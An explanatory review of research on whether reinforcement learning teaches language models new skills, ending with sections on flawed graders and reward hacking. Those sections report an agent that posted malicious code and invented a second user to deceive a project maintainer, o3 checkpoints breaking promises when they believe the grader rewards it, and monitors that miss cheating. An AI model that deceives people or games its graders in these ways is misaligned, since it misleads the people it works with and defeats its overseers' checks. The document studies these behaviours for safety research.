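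Changing 5–30% of the weights in a model with 7 billion parameters still alters 350 million to 2.1 billion numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across nearly all parts of the network, so training had not just adjusted one layer that controls style.

Akgül and colleagues matched the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by training even fewer weights. They left the base model's weights unchanged, added new ones equal to less than 0.5% of the total, and trained these to copy the trained model's probabilities on 100 problems. This shows that the improvement can be stored in few weights, but it doesn't show how hard the improvement was to find.

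### A small change or the skill itself?

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the model already has, and that a much cheaper method can do the same. Their method samples 20 answers to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that received both right and wrong answers. It then trains the model once on those answers, rewarding or penalizing only the tokens about which the base model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cost about $5 and raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two released versions of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

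Akgül and colleagues say their method uses no reinforcement learning, but it learns from scores on the model's own sampled answers and calculates advantages the same way as GRPO. It omits the repeated sampling from the model as it changes. It also does not match the strongest runs. On AIME 2024, it brought Qwen2.5-32B to 11.7%, while the DAPO version of the same model scored 44.8% in *Sparse but Critical*. The two studies used different settings, but such a large gap suggests that longer training adds something the low-compute method does not.

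The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. As with the 20-step solution, choices that are each fairly likely can be very unlikely together. It took 38 swaps to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy. If the base model made each of 38 choices correctly 30% of the time, it would get them all right about once in 10^20 attempts. In practice, many of the swapped words are interchangeable and other routes lead to the answer, since the base model solved 8% of those problems without help. The experiments don't show how many of the choices were essential.

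These results do show that the base model lacked a way to make the right choices consistently. Its uncertainty predicted well where the trained model's probabilities would differ most from its own. But its first choices, power sampling and fixed rules each failed to supply most of the right words on AIME. Scores on complete answers provided the missing information about which choices tend to work. Being good at mathematics includes knowing when to check a result, as well as how.

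Better choices help only if the model can continue correctly from them. In another AIME problem, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the hybrid assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model then supplied a "Wait" that introduced a justified doubt, but the hybrid kept the assumption and answered 959 instead of 480. The base model, the hybrid and the trained model each failed all 16 attempts at that problem.

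## When training goes beyond the starting model

In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts, while in the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues it increased that number. Before this training, Yue and colleagues' model could already solve most of the test problems with enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues' model could do the parts of its task but had not been trained to combine them.

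Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities without first saying what the starting model can do. Qu proposes measuring two things before training:

- Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts.
- Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each component skill when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. Qu uses the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can ruin a solution.

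Together these define three regimes, each with its own prediction:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | Predicted effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | Large gain in pass@1, little gain at large k |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Present | Gains at both small and large k if some solutions earn a reward, otherwise none |
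| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one missing | Little or none until the model learns the missing skill |

A model might also solve a task while failing the tests of its component skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are wrong, that the model has memorized answers, or that it uses another method.

### Two operations on five digits

Qu tested the scheme on three small models with one to two billion parameters. The task uses two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checks every step.

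Qu first fine-tuned several copies of each model. Some copies learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some then also got 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All copies then went through the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO:

| What the copy had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
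| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The copies that had learned F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any test problems before GRPO. Both Qwen models still solved none afterwards.

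Gemma improved because it had a few successes to learn from. Before GRPO, according to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its chance of success per attempt was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, it would have a 64% chance of no successes in 9,600 attempts at the test problems. A score of zero on a test therefore doesn't prove that a model has no successes to learn from in training.

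Where Qwen3 could already produce complete solutions, the results roughly fit the predictions. With 100 combined examples, it gained 39 points in pass@1 and 30 in pass@64. With 300, it gained 24 points in pass@1 and only 11 in pass@64, although pass@64 had little room left to rise.

Measuring component skills was less useful for predicting the effect of GRPO. The copies that had learned F and then 300 combined examples still failed nearly every question about G by itself, so they would count as missing a skill under the scheme. But GRPO improved all three, because they could use G inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves on predictions based on full-solution support. These skills did affect how easily a model could get its first complete solutions. Training on 100 combined examples was enough for the copies that knew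 both operations but not for those that knew only F.

### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on text they had generated themselves, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did. The models had 100 million parameters, and the text consisted of word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. In tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

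On new problems of the same length, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, no matter how hard the training problems were. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of these new problems with enough attempts.

The pretrained model could sometimes solve longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which Zhang and colleagues call its edge of competence. By contrast, training on these problems raised pass@128 both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues report that such gains disappear if the training problems are too easy or far too hard.

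Results from the same trained model could therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the length of the test problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the disagreement, because studies that found no gain at large k mostly used ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

In another experiment, pretraining included problems of every length in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in a second kind, and the second kind's share of the text varied. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every length. When the second kind made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, the models failed to learn to solve its longer problems. At 1%, they learned to solve those with up to 20 operations. The threshold may be very different for larger models and ordinary text, and 1% of this text was still 100 million tokens.

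Many developers add mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict text, but from a narrower set chosen to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, pass@1 was highest when most of the computing went to mid-training and a little went to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, more reinforcement learning helped, but combining it with mid-training still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

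### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can work. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They trained each checkpoint with GRPO alone, with imitation of one worked solution per problem, or with imitation followed by GRPO.

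After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of the usual rule-of-thumb amount for a model of this size, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve and are excluded from these figures. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone matched imitation followed by GRPO, even though GRPO alone showed the model no worked solutions.

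GRPO alone raised pass@32. In the longer route, imitation raised it substantially, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing reported in other studies comes from the earlier imitation, not from reinforcement learning itself. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems mostly refines those, while one that hasn't must find its own.

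But both routes led to about the same pass@32, well above the pretrained model's. The narrowing appears only if the fine-tuned model is the baseline. Imitating about 23 different solutions per problem gave an even higher pass@32 than GRPO did, so learning from others' varied solutions can widen a model's range more than its own exploration does.

Earlier imitation also can't fully explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, because their base models had only been pretrained, though modern pretraining may already include enough worked solutions to have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues point to mid-training as a likely reason Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also drew fewer answers, at most 32 per problem, while some of the base models tested by Yue and colleagues overtook their trained versions only after hundreds.

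On MATH, a harder set of problems, GRPO alone did worse than imitation. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters scored higher before and after GRPO but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in math and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from GRPO much larger. GRPO then matched imitation of one solution per problem. Across checkpoints, a higher pass@k before training generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards, which is evidence for Qu's emphasis on full-solution support.

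### When every sampled answer fails

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the model a little help with such problems. Their method has three steps, which they repeat three times:

1. Draw 256 answers to each training problem and record how many attempts the model needs to solve it.
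2. Have a teacher model write solutions to a few problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Run GRPO on harder problems, but include enough solvable ones that many groups contain both right and wrong answers.

The fine-tuning uses only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but it only has to make correct answers common enough for GRPO to reinforce them. If it raises the chance of success on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the share of groups of eight answers with at least one correct answer rises from 0.08% to 7.7%.

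Cai and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each, counting a problem once for every model that failed it. After training, they solved 226 of those but failed on 38 that they had solved before. These counts are not exact. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper counts 86 unsolved problems before training, but the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

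The models learned from a teacher's solutions as well as through reinforcement learning. The comparison with ordinary RLVR can't show how much of the gain came from those solutions and how much from the choice of problems.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, whereas the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 60% within 1,024 attempts in the temperature experiments by Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe. A tight limit on answer length could explain the low score, in which case part of the gain would come from finishing more answers. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 to 37%, slightly more than the 33% it reached with the curriculum.

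### A trillion parameters

All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They gave it no worked solutions from people or other models.

Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose at first during early training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early rise in pass@1024 is evidence against the view that training only selects among solutions the starting model could already produce, though some of the rise may come from learning the required answer format, which earned its own reward.

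Size made a large difference. After 3,600 training steps, the trillion-parameter model scored 89% on AIME 2024. A model with 104 billion parameters reached only about 71%, even after 5,200 steps. Tang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of this smaller model to imitate the larger one's solutions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
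| 104 billion parameters, distillation | 86.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 trillion parameters, first round of reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

As in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, distillation improved the smaller model more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. But here the teacher had developed its long reasoning through reinforcement learning on its own answers. Reasoning developed this way in one model can therefore help another, although the larger model's broader pretrained knowledge must also have contributed.

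The trillion-parameter model also improved by learning from its own answers. Tang and colleagues took its shortest correct answers, had the model remove redundant parts, and trained the original pretrained model to imitate the edited answers. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%.

Tang and colleagues call a model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". They write that reinforcement learning cannot invent a concept or proof technique that is missing from the pretraining text. Their run doesn't establish this, because they tracked pass@1024 only in early training and did not vary what the model had learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly, using models that had barely seen one kind of story, but those models were 10,000 times smaller.

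### A run that solved nothing new

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives more detail on the cancelled project described earlier, in which the starting model solved 20 of 30 mathematics problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The starting model was Qwen3-14B, which had learned to write out long reasoning before this run. Since it could solve two thirds of the problems, we would expect mostly amplification under Qu's scheme.

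The result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The two models differed on one problem, and only ten problems were left on which training could have shown something new. Even if training had made a quarter of such problems solvable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of these ten became solvable. Pass@1 rose by only 2.1 points, so the run hadn't taught the model much. Verma calls the result decisive for that setup, but not a universal theorem.

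The run also damaged the model. Its AIME score when reasoning at length fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Another run, which trained only a small set of added weights, left that score nearly unchanged at 46.7%. The two runs differed in other ways too, but the damage may partly explain why the first run found no new solutions.

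## Whether the judge's skill limits the model

Once a model is better than the people who train it, their scores may be wrong and their questions too easy to improve it further. How far it can improve may depend on who or what judges its answers. Researchers have tested human experts, judges who know less than the model, proof checkers, and flawed automatic graders.

### Learning from a weaker judge

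In 2023, nobody could test how well people would train a model far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, straight from pretraining, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

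1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with a perfect teacher − teacher's score)

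If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with a perfect teacher 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. If the student had only matched the teacher's 60%, it would have recovered none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
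| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some students close in size to their teachers |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The students nearly always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues explain that a weak teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows, not teach it anything new. The largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well after reading five worked examples, which fits this explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poor judge can select among a model's existing abilities, but it isn't evidence that such a judge can help build new ones.

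Burns and colleagues improved results on language questions by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with its teacher.

The poor result on preferences matters most for RLHF, because predicting preferences is the reward model's job. Burns and colleagues did not train a model against these reward models. Such training could have exploited the reward models' remaining errors, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. When the reward model was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the examples was complete, because it was learning the teacher's mistakes. Stopping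 when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

The experiment may also make weak teaching look easier than it will be. The large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who were better at these tasks than the small model. A model that surpasses everyone will have no such text to learn from.

Later theory explains why copying the teacher is a danger. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount on which they disagree:

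student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has zero disagreement, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The paper's other results, for tasks where the model chooses a category, also relate the student's performance to the teacher's accuracy and to how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy.

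### When experts correct the answer key

Work on database queries has since shown how much harm poor feedback can do in reinforcement learning. SQL is the standard language for getting information out of databases. In the benchmark BIRD, a model receives a question in English, a database and some notes, and must write an SQL query that returns the answer. Human experts score 92.96% on it.

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) report that SQL experts checked about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found errors in 61% of them. The reference query was wrong in 52% of the examples. One question was about users with a tweet that had over 1,000 likes, but its reference query searched for more than 10. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 found only 24.5% of the errors, though 90.6% of the errors it reported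 were real. A second expert reviewed the experts' first corrections and rejected 16.2% of them.

The researchers then used RLVR to train Kimi-K2.6, a leading open model, and tested it on 498 questions that other experts had corrected. In one version of the test, the experts had corrected only the reference queries, and in the other they had also corrected the questions and notes. The scores in the first three rows follow from the differences that Zhu and Choi report:

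| Training | Only queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Kimi | 81% | 85% |
| Original examples, improved reward | 74% | 80% |
| Corrected examples, ordinary reward | 89% | 90% |
| Corrected examples, improved reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the original examples made the model worse than no training, although there were 3.8 times as many of them. The model had learned the mistakes in the answer key. In a related test, a model trained on uncorrected examples removed duplicates correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

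Training with a flawed teacher improved the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments but made Kimi worse. The kind of error may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students surpassed their teachers more easily when the teachers' errors were hard to imitate, and forgetting to remove duplicates is easy to imitate. Kimi was also already good at writing queries, so a bad answer key could do more harm.

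The ordinary reward was also flawed, because a query earned full marks if it returned the same result as the reference query on one database. According to a program that compares the logic of two queries, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference. For example, one query averaged the prices of single items when the question asked for the average order total, and it got the right number only because each of that customer's orders contained one item. The share of such lucky matches did not fall over 300 training steps.

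The improved reward gives these queries 0.8 instead of 1. It doesn't reject them outright because the comparison program can fail too. Even this small penalty can matter in a method such as GRPO. Suppose all eight queries for a question return the right result, but three do so by luck. With the ordinary reward, every query scores 1 and the model learns nothing from them. With the improved reward, the mean is 0.925, so training makes the five correct queries more likely and the three lucky ones less likely.

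The penalty has less effect on hard questions. If two queries are correct, two are lucky and four fail, the mean reward is 0.45, and training still makes the lucky queries more likely because they score above the mean.

The improved reward also takes off points if the model doesn't turn each note into a requirement and check its query against that requirement. In a pilot test, ignored notes accounted for 8 of 33 failures before this change and 1 of 23 after it.

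### Did the model pass its teachers?

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model exceeded the human score of 92.96%. On the test with uncorrected questions, it did so only by answering each question 16 times and taking the most common result, which gave 93.0%. That lead is less than one question out of 498, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. With everything corrected, a single answer per question scored 93.8%, but the human score is within the margin of error there too. The human experts had also taken a different test, BIRD's own. The model has probably reached about the level of an expert, but there is no good evidence that it went further.

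These experts could still raise a model to their own level or slightly above it, because several of them checked each example and had time to argue about it, and a group like that makes fewer mistakes than one expert working alone. But a test with an answer key written by experts can't show that a model is better than the whole group, because any answer that differs from the key counts as wrong. Of the trained model's remaining failures, 69% came from ambiguous questions that it had interpreted in a different but valid way. The scores also don't show whether the original Kimi could have written the same queries with more attempts.

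Experts also have to find questions that the model can't yet answer. In 2025, an expert helping to train OpenAI's models told The Information that this was getting harder. He could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't.

He is one person in one field, and he may have used up his best ideas on the earlier model. If the problem is widespread, though, teachers could run out of useful questions before they lose the ability to judge answers. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

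Models can write questions themselves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which one model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them, with the difficulty adjusted as the solver improves. The tasks help only if they stay varied, solvable and relevant to what people want the model to do. The solver's answers also need a judge, which is much easier to provide in formal mathematics than in linguistics.

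### AlphaProof and its proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from millions of problems for which it had no human-written formal proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes proofs in the formal language Lean, so that a program can check every step. A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes the next step and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search algorithm uses the network to explore many possible proofs, much as AlphaGo Zero explored possible games.

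AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. For reinforcement learning, it needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them.

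Many translations did not match the original problem, but this did little harm because a mistranslated statement is still a valid problem, and Lean can check a proof of it. In the SQL examples, by contrast, a wrong reference query gave the model the wrong score.

Each step in a proof subtracts one point from its score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with a three-step part and a seven-step part scores −7, not −10.

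At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored at silver-medal level. They took days on some problems, far longer than the contestants had.

During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's success rate on problems kept out of training also rose steadily from that of the initial network, which had only imitated human proofs. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulated steps of search per problem, a rate that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search.

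This resembles a pass@k test in which the earlier model never catches up. It is strong evidence that reinforcement learning added something that no practical number of extra attempts could supply. An even larger search with an earlier version might still have found the same proofs. AlphaProof learned from a search over individual steps, so the result may not apply to language models that only receive a score for a whole answer.

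AlphaProof trained again on each problem that remained unsolved. A model wrote many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practiced on those before returning to the original. In two of the test sets, this solved another 15% of the problems beyond those solved by 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

Many of the gains from the extra training came within the first 50 chip-days per problem, but even that is 100 times as much computing as the 12-hour search used. The comparison doesn't show what a search with the same amount of computing would have achieved.

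Other systems soon did better in competitions. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each written formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

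### The Riemann hypothesis

People who write competition problems already know the solutions. Mathematicians had been trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

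The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Lean checked every step, so people only had to make sure that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Judging the proof therefore took none of the skill needed to find it.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof shows that a person and a model together can surpass what every mathematician had managed before. Alpöge's remark suggests that by the end the model was contributing more than he was.

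The proof was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a computer can often find by trying many candidates, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

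These proofs show that AI can do mathematics that people had tried and failed to do. They are much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning contributed, because the models had also learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics in pretraining, and they worked with tools, large amounts of computing and sometimes expert guidance.

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing a copy of the model from before that training on the same problems, with the same tools and computing. No such comparison seems to be public for the models behind the 2026 proofs. AlphaProof's results make it plausible that reinforcement learning with a proof checker contributed a lot to those proofs, but AlphaProof is a much smaller system with a different design.

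### Models that learn about their graders

Most tasks have no proof checker. Paul Christiano, an RLHF researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that current training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in a November 2026 lecture that models are learning to game their graders as they become more capable.

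Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. To complete a task, it posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the project's maintainer blocked it, it invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. The case shows that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but not that training on scores was the cause.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause more directly. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used copies of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes the grader will reward. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

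To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy read documents that stated the reverse. Putting this information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognized a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

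| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Over the run, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences in 14 coding tests where the grader and another authority preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's behavior changed comparatively little over the run. So the model had not just become easier to influence with documents.

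The researchers compared the same model at different points in one run, so their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to take its grader into account. However, the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the copies they tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The documents shifted the ordinary model's behavior towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and shifted the cheating version's behavior by 86 points. A flaw in one grader may therefore affect how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to that flaw.

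### Why the same flaw costs more in a stronger model

A flaw in a grader does no harm until an answer exploits it. If a model has a 1 in 100 million chance of exploiting a flaw in any one answer, a training run with a million answers has about a 1% chance of ever rewarding the exploit. If a stronger model's chance is 1 in 100,000, the same run will reward the exploit about ten times, and each reward makes the model more likely to repeat it.

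How far the trick spreads depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. As in the earlier calculation for flawed arguments, suppose training keeps only accepted answers, in their old proportions. The share that cheat is then the chance of a successful trick divided by the chance of either kind of success:

| | Honest success | Successful trick | Accepted answers that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
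| Weaker model, ordinary task | 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Stronger model, ordinary task | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Stronger model, very hard task | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

On ordinary tasks, the stronger model cheats more often than the weaker one, but still rarely, because it can usually do the work. The danger is greatest on very hard tasks, which developers need more of as a model improves. The same grader can therefore work well for one model and fail for the next.

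Stronger models' reward hacks are also harder to spot. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and have caused some real incidents.

Some graders have little outside evidence to go on. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a reward for matching the majority will make that answer more common. Yang and colleagues warn that the less such feedback depends on independent evidence, the more easily models can exploit it. When one model writes the tasks, another solves them and a third grades them, all three can adapt to one another while their results get worse by any outside standard.

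### What better graders can repair

Developers can often fix a flaw they know about. Experts corrected BIRD's examples, for instance, and a program caught queries that gave the right answer by luck. Corrections like these can improve a model's real performance as well as keep it from exploiting the flaw.

Flaws that nobody has found are harder to deal with. Developers can add a monitor, a program that checks for cheating and takes away the reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, cheats in a way the monitor catches 9% of the time, and cheats in a way it misses 1% of the time. Without the monitor, a third of the accepted answers would be cheating. With it, the share falls to about 5%, but the monitor can't detect any of the cheating that remains. On a task that the model solves honestly 0.1% of the time, with the same rates of cheating, 91% of the accepted answers would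 still be cheating.

Hu and colleagues propose another use for the monitor. When it detects a trick, their method lets the model learn from that answer but stores what it learns in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove tricks the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

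Even a flawless grader could not distinguish a model that wants to help from one that wants a high score, because both would give the same answers throughout training. They might behave differently later, on work that nobody grades. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling systems far more capable than people.
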